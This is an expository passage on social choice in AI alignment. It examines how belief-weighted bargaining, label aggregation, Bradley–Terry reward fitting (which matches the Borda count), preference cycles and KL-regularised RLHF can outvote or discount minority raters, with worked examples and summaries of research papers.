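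The deal requires weights that change with what the robot sees. Critch derives the change like this:

1. Alice and Bob each score every possible policy for the robot by their own expected utility, using their own beliefs. They want a Pareto optimal policy, which is one that nobody can improve for one of them without making it worse for the other. If they can also choose between policies by lottery, every such policy maximises *w*₁E₁[*U*₁] + *w*₂E₂[*U*₂] for some pair of weights.
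2. Each expectation is an average over what the robot might observe. For Alice, an observation *o* contributes *P*₁(*o*) × E₁[*U*₁ given *o*], where *P*₁(*o*) is the probability that Alice gave it.
3. What the robot does after seeing *o* affects only the terms for *o*, which are *w*₁*P*₁(*o*)E₁[*U*₁ given *o*] + *w*₂*P*₂(*o*)E₂[*U*₂ given *o*]. So it has to act as if Alice's weight were *w*₁*P*₁(*o*) and Bob's were *w*₂*P*₂(*o*).

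Dividing both by their sum makes the new weights add up to 1:

new *w*₁ = *w*₁*P*₁(*o*) / (*w*₁*P*₁(*o*) + *w*₂*P*₂(*o*))

This has the same form as Bayes' rule for updating beliefs, but it changes how much each person's goals count. If Alice and Bob had the same beliefs, the probabilities would cancel out and the weights would stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

Suppose a permissive source and a harm objector share the assistant from the painkiller example, with equal weights. When a user asks about dangerous doses, the permissive source thinks there is a 0.9 chance that the user will go on to mention a child, and the objector thinks the chance is 0.3. Then two users in a row mention a child:

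| | Permissive source | Harm objector |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Multiplied by the probability each gave | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Weight after the first user | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Multiplied again | 0.675 | 0.075 |
| Weight after the second user | 0.9 | 0.1 |

If a third user doesn't mention a child, the weights move back to about 0.56 and 0.44. In the meantime, the objector has less influence over everything the assistant does. If the objector also cares about privacy, that concern now counts a fifth as much as before, although the predictions had nothing to do with privacy.

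### A bet or suppression?

The objector makes up half of the sources but has a tenth of the influence, so by head count it is **discounted**. But it agreed to this in advance because it thought it would probably gain. Critch describes the policy as settling a bet, and someone who loses a fair bet hasn't been suppressed.

The fairness of the bet depends on what the two sides know. Critch assumes that they know each other's beliefs and still disagree, but accepts that this is unrealistic if one has seen evidence the other hasn't. If the permissive source has read thousands of these conversations and the objector has read none, the objector is being taken advantage of.

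Both sides can also lose by betting. If the cake is equally likely to look red or green, Alice and Bob each get an average of 15 from their deal, but each would get 20 from splitting the cake. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* makes a similar point about cases where the system knows more than the people it serves, and suggests trying to bring their beliefs together.

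People lose influence when they predict poorly, even if they are in the majority. Suppose a majority starts with a weight of 0.9 and gives each observation a probability of 0.3, while a minority starts with a weight of 0.1 and gives each a probability of 0.9. After two observations their weights are equal, and after a third the majority's weight falls to 0.25.

A minority could still be at a disadvantage if most of the system's observations come from people unlike them. The minority's predictions might be accurate for their own community but poor for the average user.

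Consistency does play a part in this result. Suppose the robot starts with equal weights and keeps them. Beforehand, it rates the colour deal at 27 and an even split at 20. But once it sees a red cake, giving everything to Alice scores only 0.5 × 30 = 15, less than the 20 for an even split, so it abandons its plan and splits the cake. To stick to the plan, it has to give Bob less weight than Alice once it sees that the cake is red.

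The robot could also be consistent by using a single set of probabilities for everyone and keeping the weights fixed. Nobody would then lose influence for predicting badly, but the robot would ignore Alice's and Bob's own beliefs when judging what is good for them. So consistency forces the weights to shift only if the robot has also promised to serve each source according to its own beliefs.

Raters don't make such a bet. If a company, without asking raters first, gave less weight to those who predicted badly, it would lack the consent that makes Critch's result easy to accept.

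### The bet in a simulation

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a small agent that works this way. It moved around a grid representing a frozen lake, with two kinds of goal. Principal 1 wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed every move would work as intended, while Principal 2 wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed a move would slip in an unintended direction 20% of the time.

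In one run where every move succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2 but turned towards goal 1 after eight moves. Each success multiplied Principal 1's weight relative to Principal 2's by 1/0.8, so eight successes increased it about sixfold.

In the other run, moves could slip, and the first one did. Principal 1 had considered slips impossible, so its weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2. No later observation could have restored that weight, because anything multiplied by zero is zero. Under this rule, a source that treats a possible event as impossible can lose all its influence in one step.

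Desai and colleagues were concerned that a losing principal might want to end the cooperation. They estimated the reward each loser expected at every step by running 100 simulations under the loser's beliefs. In the first run, Principal 2's expected reward stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. In the second, Principal 1's expected reward collapsed as soon as the move slipped.

The experiment shows that the method behaves as the theorem predicts in a very simple world. It also suggests that a losing source may not object until it is too late to change much. It doesn't show how real people would react to losing, since the principals were only sets of beliefs and goals.

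### When one person outweighs everyone else

A weighted sum needs a common scale. If a source doubles all its utility numbers, its preferences stay the same, but its influence on the total doubles. One solution is variance normalisation, which rescales utilities so that every source's have the same variance across the possible outcomes.

Thomas Cederborg, in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, points out that this can give complete control to one person with extreme preferences. Suppose there are a million possible outcomes, and an ordinary person scores the half they like 1 and the half they dislike 0. The standard deviation of these scores is 0.5, so rescaling it to 1 makes the gap between good and bad outcomes 2.

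A fanatic scores one outcome 1 and the other 999,999 outcomes 0. The standard deviation is about 0.001, so rescaling widens the gap between that outcome and the rest to about 1,000. The fanatic can outweigh almost 500 ordinary people who all dislike that outcome and agree on a better one.

The fanatic's power grows with the square root of the number of outcomes. With about 3 × 10²⁰ outcomes, the fanatic would outweigh eight billion people. A powerful AI could plausibly have that many outcomes to choose from, since Cederborg counts every possible design for a successor AI as one.

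Here a single dissenter's preferences outweigh almost everyone else's. Few people, if any, have preferences this extreme, but anyone could gain by pretending to. The problem also depends on how utilities are scaled. If everyone's utilities ran from 0 to 1, two ordinary people could outweigh the dissenter, and the system would be just as coherent.

### Weighing a strong minority against a weak majority

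Giving some extra influence to people who care a great deal may still be desirable. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, but only where these idealised wishes agree strongly enough.

In Yudkowsky's example, a strong and clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled preference held by 60%, so a majority doesn't automatically prevail. A preference is muddled if it contradicts itself, as when someone would complain both about getting a banana and about not getting one. Yudkowsky gave no formula, but if influence were the number of people multiplied by the strength of their preference, each person in the 10% would have to care more than six times as much as each person in the 60% to outweigh them.

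Yudkowsky also wanted blocking an action to be easier than getting one approved, so that a minority with strong objections could stop something without imposing its own plans. The later account on the website Arbital, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives the example of animal-rights activists, who could protect animals because few other people would strongly want to harm them. When people want different things, as with pizza toppings, the AI should leave them alone.

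"Coherence" here mostly means agreement between people, so requiring more of it makes the AI do less, and fewer people get overruled. But the proposal discounts people whose own wishes are inconsistent. It also replaces what people say with what they would supposedly want on reflection, so an AI could dismiss a sincere objection as a mistake. Yudkowsky recognised this danger when humans hold the power, and wouldn't believe a politician who claimed to be following someone's true wishes despite that person's protests.

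In one later version, delegates for every person would negotiate an agreement, knowing that if they failed, a randomly chosen person's wishes would decide everything. This forces a majority to take minorities seriously. But Cederborg noticed that it gives the most leverage to people who want to hurt others.

Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, which would be 100 times as bad as a good future would be good. For everyone else, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, slightly worse than getting nothing. They would therefore be willing to give the 1% the entire future in return for not being harmed. In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that this was reason enough not to start negotiations from such a lottery.

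Without the lottery, a majority does not need to negotiate. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* describes a united 51% who would mildly enjoy seeing the other 49% suffer. Under any rule that must choose an option that wins every head-to-head vote, the AI would hurt the 49% as much as it could, however strongly they objected.

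## From many annotators to one reward

Most raters never negotiate how much their ratings will count. They rate answers, and the company decides how to use the ratings. It usually turns them into labels, then fits a reward model to the labels. Dissenting raters can lose influence at either step.

### Turning ratings into labels

Suppose a company shows each pair of replies to several raters but wants only one label per pair. The obvious label is the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues say that many prominent AI developers have used majority labels and dismissed the size of the majority as noise.

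On any one pair, the raters on the losing side are outvoted, and the label doesn't record how close the vote was. If 60% of people prefer the painkiller reply with the number in it, the majority will choose that reply about 65% of the time in a panel of three and about 98% of the time in a panel of 101. The reward model is trained only on the labels, so the cautious 40% look like 35% of the population with the smaller panel and 2% with the larger one. Over many pairs they are **discounted**, and hiring more raters per pair discounts them further.

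Another option is an agreement filter, which keeps only the pairs that raters agree on and so excludes both sides of every dispute. Users can still ask about the disputed topics, as they can about the divisive statements that Anthropic left out of the constitution it wrote with public input. If the assistant's earlier training already inclined it to give out the number, the filter removes the cautious raters' judgments and leaves that inclination in place.

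This is what each method does when six of ten raters prefer the reply with the number:

| What the company keeps | What the reward model sees | What happens to the four cautious raters |
|---|---|---|
| Every rating | Six choices one way and four the other | Outvoted |
| The majority's choice | One choice, for the number | Outvoted here, discounted over many pairs |
| Unanimous pairs only | Nothing | Excluded, along with the other six |
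| One rater's choice, picked at random | One choice, with a 60% chance of being for the number | Outvoted, but they keep their 40% share over many pairs |

### What a forced choice hides

Raters usually have to pick one reply even if they would accept both. This doesn't exclude anyone, but it does lose information.

*Hidden Consensus* looked at what a forced choice leaves out. Its opening example is the date of Malaysia's independence. Malaya became independent in 1957 but joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia only in 1963, so people might reasonably accept either year.

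The study used 107 prompts based on Malaysian online discussions, with three AI-written replies to each. For each prompt, three of the 20 Malaysian participants marked every reply as acceptable or not and gave a short reason. This produced 321 "preference events", each made up of one person's verdicts on one prompt. In 70% of them, the participant accepted more than one reply. On 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two replies were acceptable to a majority, so a label that named a single winner would have discarded a reply that most raters accepted.

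The 79% figure mostly reflects how readily participants accepted replies. They accepted about 65% of the replies they saw. If they had accepted replies at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more replies with majority support.

The participants' written reasons are better evidence that they had real grounds for accepting several replies. On a question about using Malay in a private company, all three accepted a pragmatic reply about corporate life. Two also accepted a reply that discussed the tension between national identity and business norms, because they thought it explained that tension well.

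The study also found that single-winner labels distorted which replies looked popular. Replies in position A had majority support on 79 prompts and those in position C on 73, but A won on 57 prompts and C on only 14. These win totals depend heavily on how the researchers broke ties, because 44 of the prompts had no unique winner.

Discarding an acceptable reply doesn't necessarily hurt a dissenter. In the language example, everyone accepted the winning reply, so nobody was overruled. The more serious problem is that a forced choice can miss a reply everyone accepts. Suppose six of the painkiller raters prefer a reply with just the number, four prefer one with just the helpline, and all ten would accept a reply with both. If each rater has to pick a favourite, the reply with both gets no votes.

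### Keeping the disagreement

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how much the labelling method matters. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate AI replies to gender-related prompts on five-point scales for toxicity and four other qualities. About three people rated each of the 1,761 replies.

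The researchers turned the toxicity ratings into training data in five ways and trained seven small models on each version. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model straight from comparisons without fitting a separate reward model first. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the models' answers from 0 to 1. These are the average changes compared with the same models before training:

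| Training data | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All ratings | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rating at random | −0.146 |
| Unanimous ratings only | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than using majority labels did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives.

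Whether a lone dissenter can affect the label seems to explain the results better than the amount of data does. Keeping every rating gave the models about three times as much data as using one label per reply, but averaging did almost as well with only one label per reply. An average doesn't preserve disagreement, but a lone dissenter can change it, which isn't true of a majority rating. The experiment wasn't designed to separate this explanation from others.

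The poor result for unanimous ratings is weaker evidence about agreement filters than it seems. Raters differed on about 85% of the replies, which left only about 15% for training. Much of this disagreement was probably mild, because the study counted "agree" and "strongly agree" as different ratings.

The experiment also measured toxicity, not whether the models treated dissenters fairly. Men had about 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating, so a less toxic model isn't an equal improvement by everyone's standards.

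Ali and colleagues also trained models on women's and men's ratings separately. The models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. The gap between keeping all ratings and using majority labels was more than twice as large, at 0.084, so the labelling rule mattered more than the raters' gender in this study. This fits the rival hypothesis that dissenters lose because of the chosen rule or data.

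The study covered one subject area. The researchers checked GPT-4o-mini's scores against two experts on only 50 answers, with 85% agreement. They removed about a quarter of the people they first recruited, for reasons such as failing attention checks, finishing too fast and giving the same rating on all five scales.

### Fitting a reward to everyone's choices

Once the company has its comparisons, it usually fits the reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula. If answers A and B have rewards *r*_A and *r*_B, the formula says that a rater will choose A with probability

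P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. To find the rewards that best predict the raters' choices, the company minimises a loss, which adds up the following term over every comparison:

log(1 + e^−(*r*_chosen − *r*_rejected))

The term is small if the chosen answer has a much higher reward and large if it has a much lower one. It doesn't include who made the choice, so ten people who disagree can have the same effect on the fit as one person who keeps changing their mind.

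With only two answers, the best-fitting reward reproduces the pooled vote. If 60% of raters always choose A and 40% always choose B, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and its fitted reward is higher than B's by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

But suppose the 60% only slightly prefer A and choose it 55% of the time, while the 40% choose B 95% of the time. A then wins

0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.35

of the comparisons. B gets the higher reward, by about 0.62, and the minority prevails. Pooling therefore doesn't always discount minorities. With these numbers, the minority wins whenever members of the majority choose A less than 80% of the time.

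This seems fair if people choose inconsistently because they don't care much. Inconsistent choices count as weak preferences under the formula, but people may just be tired or find the question confusing. A small group that always answers the same way then gains influence relative to a larger group that answers carelessly. Members of the majority could also exaggerate their preference for A by choosing it every time, and so get their way.

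### Why the fit follows the Borda count

With more than two answers, the ranking by reward matches a voting rule from the eighteenth century, the Borda count. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a random rater prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. Halpern and colleagues give the proof, which assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each answer any score:

1. At the lowest point of the loss, changing one answer's reward slightly makes no difference.
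2. This happens only if the answer's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate, which is its Borda score.
3. An answer with a higher reward always has a higher average predicted win rate. So ranking the answers by reward gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score.

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo found the equation in step 2 before Bradley and Terry rediscovered it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell brought the result into the study of RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2024).

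The Borda count can favour a compromise over the majority's first choice. Suppose there are three painkiller replies: A gives only the number, B gives the number and a helpline, and C gives only the helpline. Six raters rank them A, B, C, and four rank them B, C, A. These are the pooled win rates:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (number only) | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
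| B (both) | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C (helpline only) | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest reward, although six of the ten raters prefer A to B. B would also win if the two camps traded rankings, so by the test for telling outvoting from discounting, the rule favours the compromise and discounts people who want only the number, who are the majority here. Many people would still find B a sensible choice. Halpern and colleagues mention a common complaint that this tendency can reward bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

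With majority labels, A would win instead. Halpern and colleagues point out that fitting a reward to such labels follows Copeland's rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority votes they win. A wins both of its votes, B wins one and C wins none.

The result also depends on which replies the company compares. If fewer than one in five of the sampled replies are type C, A gets the highest reward, and if more than one in five are, B does. Whoever generates the replies can therefore change the winner even if everyone's opinions stay the same.

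### What pooled comparisons can't reveal

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, argue that a single assistant for people with different preferences should maximise their average reward. Pooled fitting doesn't do this. In their example, three equally large groups value the length of a summary like this:

| | Group that likes long summaries | Group that likes short summaries | Group that slightly prefers medium | Average |
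|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average reward but rank first in the pooled fit, winning about 50.3% of their comparisons with each of the other lengths. The formula limits how much strong preferences count. Someone who already chooses long summaries over medium ones 95% of the time can't add much to the long summaries' total by liking them even more.

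Choosing medium isn't obviously a mistake, since either of the other lengths would leave two of the groups with nothing. But Shirali and colleagues reject rules that protect the worst-off group, because comparisons only reveal the gaps between rewards within a group. Adding 10 to all of one group's rewards would fit the data equally well but could change which group counts as worst off.

They found the same pattern in a survey that asked 5,101 Americans whether they would consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They used the answers to estimate how much Republicans, Democrats and everyone else liked each option. The Borda count ranked "not too likely" first, though it was only the second or third choice of each group, while the average reward ranked "not at all likely" first. A modest change in how often each option appeared in the comparisons also changed the Borda winner.

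A company can't solve this problem by collecting more anonymous comparisons. Suppose 40% of people choose A 999 times out of 1,000, and the other 60% choose B nine times out of ten. B wins 54% of the comparisons, but under the Bradley–Terry formula the average reward favours A by about 1.4. If everyone instead chose B 54% of the time, the pooled data would look the same, but the average reward would favour B. Shirali and colleagues proved that, in general, nobody can learn the ranking by average reward without information about who made which choice.

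Pooling gives an intense minority some extra influence, but less than averaging rewards would. Whether the minority should have more is a moral question. One could reasonably think counting every choice equally is fairer than letting a few people with strong feelings decide.

A little information about raters helps. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of rater and how common each is. Shirali and colleagues found a way to improve DPO when the company has pairs of comparisons from the same person.

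If the company has feedback from every group on every pair of answers, it can recover the average reward exactly. Surprisingly, their method uses only the cases where all the groups agree. Imagine two equally large camps whose members choose A 55% and 5% of the time, and take one rater from each:

- Both choose A with probability 0.55 × 0.05 = 0.0275.
- Both choose B with probability 0.45 × 0.95 = 0.4275.

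When the two agree, they choose B about 15.5 times as often as A. The natural logarithm of 15.5 is about 2.74, which equals the second camp's reward gap in favour of B (2.94) minus the first camp's gap in favour of A (0.20). The choices they agree on therefore reflect the sum of both camps' rewards.

This agreement filter excludes neither camp's view, but only because the raters sometimes choose against their own preferences. If each camp always chose its favourite, they would never agree and the filter would leave no data. Even in this example, it discards more than half of the data. Shirali and colleagues proved that no method of this direct kind can use the rest and still guarantee the right answer. They suggest instead fitting separate reward models for different people, which takes more computing power and storage.

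### Overruling everyone

The Borda result assumes that the reward model can give each answer any score. In practice, it scores answers by their features, so changing the reward for one answer also changes the rewards for others. Ge and colleagues proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) that this constraint can make the model violate even the weakest requirement for a voting rule. For a broad family of losses that includes Bradley–Terry, a reward model that adds up weighted features can rank one answer above another even though every rater prefers the second.

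For example, suppose the model's only feature is length. Every rater prefers a 50-word answer to a 20-word one, but most prefer 200 words to 400. If most comparisons are between long answers, the model learns that shorter is better and ranks the 20-word answer above the 50-word one. Real reward models use far more features, but the theorem holds even when the model's features are rich enough to express each rater's own preferences exactly.

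This shows that a view can lose for reasons unrelated to how many people hold it, though it isn't suppression of dissent, since no one disagrees about that pair. The model fits all the comparisons together, so those about other answers can outweigh a unanimous vote. Hollender and Kraiczy later extended the result to more flexible reward models, but also found that reweighting the loss can prevent the failure.

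### Cycles

A reward gives every answer a single number, so it always puts the answers in order. The pooled preferences may have no consistent order. Suppose raters compare replies X, Y and Z:

- 40% rank them X, Y, Z.
- 30% rank them Y, Z, X.
- 30% rank them Z, X, Y.

Then 70% prefer X to Y, 70% prefer Y to Z, and 60% prefer Z to X, which is a Condorcet cycle. The Borda scores are 55% for X, 50% for Y and 45% for Z, so the reward model ranks them X, Y, Z.

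That is the largest camp's ranking. If the system could follow the majority on each pair separately, it would overrule each camp on one pair. A single order instead overrules the largest camp on no pairs and each of the other camps on two. Requiring the group to be consistent produced the same pattern of losses among the seven sources judging whether to give out the painkiller information. As before, the smaller camps' judgments get full weight but are outvoted.

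According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026), Liu and colleagues proved in 2025 that under general preferences the chance of a cycle approaches certainty exponentially fast. The cycle can be anywhere among the answers, so it may not matter much. With three answers and all rankings equally likely, a large population will produce a cycle only about 9% of the time. But 20 answers contain 1,140 sets of three, so it would be surprising if none formed a cycle.

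But real preferences aren't random. Most people will prefer a clear answer to a garbled one, whatever else they disagree about. And a cycle among three poor answers won't affect what the assistant does if a better answer beats all of them.

### Telling contested answers apart

Dong, Yu and Poupart ask whether a reward model could avoid cycles by not distinguishing between the answers involved. A reward model usually works in two stages. It turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers describing it, and then turns the embedding into a reward. Two answers with the same embedding must therefore get the same reward.

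Dong and colleagues measure how much worse a reward model predicts the pooled choices than a perfect predictor would. They call this the excess loss and split it exactly into two parts:

excess loss = average *D*(*p*, *p̃*) + average *D*(*p̃*, *q*)

For each pair of replies, *p* is the actual share of raters who prefer the first one, and *q* is the share that the reward model predicts. *p̃* is the average of *p* over all pairs that have the same embedding. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability predicts outcomes that follow another.

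The first part, the embedding loss, is the information lost by treating different replies as the same. The second, the agreement cost, remains because a single set of rewards can't match the preferences the embedding reveals.

Their main example is a cycle of three answers in which each beats the next two-thirds of the time. To match this, each answer's reward would have to exceed the next one's by log 2. The gaps around the cycle would then add up to 3 log 2, but they have to add up to zero. The model's best fit is to give all three answers the same reward and predict 50% for every pair.

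Now suppose the embedding can't tell the first and third answers apart. The merged pair wins against the second answer two-thirds of the time in one comparison and one-third in the other, which averages out at 50%. The cycle has disappeared from view. These are the losses for each comparison of two different answers:

| | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding that merges two answers | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
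| Embedding that separates all three | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

More generally, they proved that the excess loss is at least the sum of two terms, provided the reward gaps stay within certain limits. The first term depends on how much information the embedding discards, and it can't rise as the embedding gets richer. The second depends on how common cycles are among the answers the embedding separates, and their lower bound on this term can't fall as the embedding gets richer. They conclude that both very crude and very rich embeddings can be worse than one in between.

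They tested this on artificial data and three real datasets: Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi), and MT-Bench (human judgments of chatbot replies). In all of them, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose as the embeddings became more detailed. The total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. They found the same pattern for DPO.

Agreement cost can rise without cycles. If 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer A to C, there is no cycle, but the formula can't fit all three percentages because the first two would require 69% to prefer A to C. So we can't infer from these results how common cycles are in real preferences.

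### Is this the pressure for coherence?

This looks like the mechanism the coherence hypothesis requires. A reward model has to be coherent, which is harder when people disagree, and the model could make it easier by ignoring the distinctions they disagree about. If it couldn't distinguish replies that mention a helpline from replies that don't, raters who care about the helpline would have no influence on whether the assistant mentions it.

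But merging the answers in the three-way cycle doesn't improve the fit. It only moves the same loss from one column to the other. More generally, merging answers doesn't improve the fit of a reward model that fits as well as it can. A richer embedding allows the model to make more distinctions, but it could still give the same rewards as before, so its best possible fit can't get worse.

Where the total loss rose in the experiments, something else must have caused it, such as training that stopped before reaching the best fit. In the DPO experiments, the researchers kept the trained model fixed and averaged its implied rewards within each group of merged answers, so they didn't optimize the rewards for each embedding.

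A different pressure could come from limited capacity. An embedding can't record everything, and training favours the distinctions that reduce the loss most. Suppose 5% of people always prefer replies with a helpline and everyone else chooses at random. People then choose the helpline reply 52.5% of the time, and ignoring the helpline raises the loss by about 0.00125 per comparison. If 95% of people always preferred the helpline, ignoring it would raise the loss by about 0.58. The larger group has 19 times as many people, but ignoring its preference would increase the loss about 460 times as much.

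A reward model that can't represent every distinction would therefore tend to drop those that only a small group cares about, and that group would be **discounted**. This follows from the formula, but Dong and colleagues didn't test it. The effect also has little to do with coherence, since it would happen even if nobody disagreed with the 5% and there were no cycles.

Dong and colleagues also asked whether training the embedding and the reward together would find the best balance between the two kinds of loss. They studied a process that repeatedly fits a reward, then shifts the pool of answers towards those with higher rewards. Neither the information lost nor the frequency of cycles is guaranteed to fall from one round to the next. In a ten-round simulation, the embedding loss and total loss both grew, while the agreement loss rose or fell depending on the size of the embedding.

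They proved that the process can settle only when all the remaining answers have the same reward. This is less alarming than it sounds, because a process that keeps favouring higher-reward answers can't stop while their rewards differ. The proof gives no reason to expect training to reliably blur the answers people disagree about.

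## How optimising a model can shrink a minority's share

A reward model scores answers, and the company then trains the assistant to write answers that score well. This training can make the assistant give one answer almost every time, even if that answer had only a modest lead among raters.

In the standard method, the company looks for the probabilities π(*y*) of giving each answer *y* that maximise

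average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here π₀ is the starting model, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as the new model's answers drift away from the starting model's. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. If training reaches the best possible result, the model's probabilities are

π(*y*) = π₀(*y*) × e^(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

where *r*(*y*) is the reward and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. With only two answers, A and B, this becomes

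odds of A over B = starting odds × e^((*r*_A − *r*_B)/β)

### From 60/40 to 98/2

With the painkiller raters split 60/40, the fitted reward gap is log(0.6/0.4), so e^(*r*_A − *r*_B) is 1.5. If the starting model gives both replies equally often, the final odds are 1.5 to the power of 1/β:

| β | Odds for the majority's reply | How often the model gives the minority's reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 40% |
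| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 31% |
| 0.1 | 57.7 to 1 | 1.7% |

When β is above 1, the minority's reply appears more than 40% of the time, because the penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, where both replies were equally likely.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves the two-answer formula for both RLHF and DPO. It reports that developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' shares to a power between 10 and 100. With an 80/20 split and a β of 0.1, the minority's answer would appear about once in a million responses. The effect is weaker when the split is closer, so at the same β a 49% minority would still get its answer about 40% of the time.

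Slocum and colleagues blame this loss on the KL penalty because a single setting, β, controls both how close the model stays to its starting point and how varied its answers are. A company that lowers β to let the model improve therefore also makes its answers less varied. Blaming the penalty is a slightly odd way to put this, since without any penalty the model would give the majority's reply every time.

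### Discounted or outvoted?

If the company wanted the assistant's replies to reflect the range of opinion among its users, the cautious raters are heavily **discounted**, because they make up 40% of the raters but only 1.7% of the replies reflect their preferences.

If the company wanted one best reply, the same raters are only **outvoted**, even if their reply never appears. Their ratings counted as much as anyone else's, and if the two camps had traded views, the cautious reply would have appeared 98.3% of the time.

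For the painkiller question, aiming for one best reply seems more sensible. Under proportional representation, a parent whose child had swallowed the tablets would have a 40% chance of not being told the number.

Proportional representation is more attractive when a question has no urgent practical answer. Slocum and colleagues imagine asking a model for the best way to reduce income inequality, when 55% of people favour a higher minimum wage, 20% education and job training, 15% a universal basic income, and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. If the rewards reproduced these shares and β were 0.1, the model would nearly always recommend a higher minimum wage. The other three proposals, which 45% of people support, would together appear in about one answer in 23,000. The model would give millions of users the same answer, although it would be a reasonable answer for any one of them.

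Sometimes favouring the majority just removes mistakes. In the public dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed with each other 37% of the time. Much of this was probably random error, and a model that reproduced those errors in proportion wouldn't be representing anyone's views.

### What the starting model contributes

The starting model rarely gives two answers equally often. This table shows how often the minority's reply appears if 40% of raters prefer it and the starting model leans one way or the other:

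| β | Starting model gives the minority's reply 10% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 40% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 31% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 1.7% | 14% |

In the first row, the starting model determines which reply the assistant favours. If that model leans towards caution, the assistant gives the cautious reply 86% of the time, although 60% of raters prefer the other one. The assistant would still favour caution if the two camps traded views. A low β weakens this inherited bias, but it does so by amplifying any lead that one reply has among the raters.

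Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the model's shares match the raters' only if β is 1 and the starting model gives every answer equal probability. Otherwise the shares differ, even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. They named the extreme case, in which training virtually disregards minority preferences, **preference collapse**. If the starting model never gives a particular answer, no reward can make the trained model give it.

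Xiao and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by having two starting models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, write pairs of answers to the same prompts. They compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two answers in each pair. These relative probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, whereas the reward models' preferences were spread much more evenly.

This is weak evidence about minority opinions, for a reason they partly give themselves. A model writes an answer in small pieces called tokens, and the probability of the answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so longer answers are far less likely. If each token has a probability of one half, an answer of 100 tokens is about a million times as likely as one of 120 tokens, even if both express the same view. To measure a view's share, one would have to add up the probabilities of all the ways of expressing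 it.

Later work supports the general worry but complicates the explanation. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) summarises a 2026 study by GX-Chen and colleagues, which found that common settings can concentrate a model on a few answers under either of the two usual forms of the KL penalty. So switching to the other form doesn't reliably help. Xiao and colleagues had already shown that a broader family of penalties leaves the starting model's bias in place.

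*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that chooses between two answers with exactly the probabilities that the pooled fit predicts. This corresponds to a β of 1 and a starting model that favours neither answer. The paper assumes that people's preferences depend in a simple additive way on features of the answers, and that users ask the same mix of questions that the raters saw. Under these assumptions, the model has the same average effect on each person's welfare as picking a rater at random for each question and giving the answer that rater would choose. Pooling the ratings therefore needn't shrink a minority's share, but the share does shrink when the company pushes the model harder towards high scores.

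Even the random-rater result doesn't protect everyone. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot responses, and calculated that some of them would be worse off with that result than with a model that chose between the two responses by tossing a coin.

### How optimisation magnifies a skewed sample

A low β also magnifies mistakes in recruiting raters. Suppose users are evenly split between two answers, but 55% of the raters prefer the first. If the model gives each answer equally often before optimisation and β is 0.1, it gives the second answer only 12% of the time afterwards. Half of the users have lost most of their share because of a recruiting error of just five percentage points. If the raters had been evenly split too, those users would have kept their proportional share of 50%, whatever the value of β.

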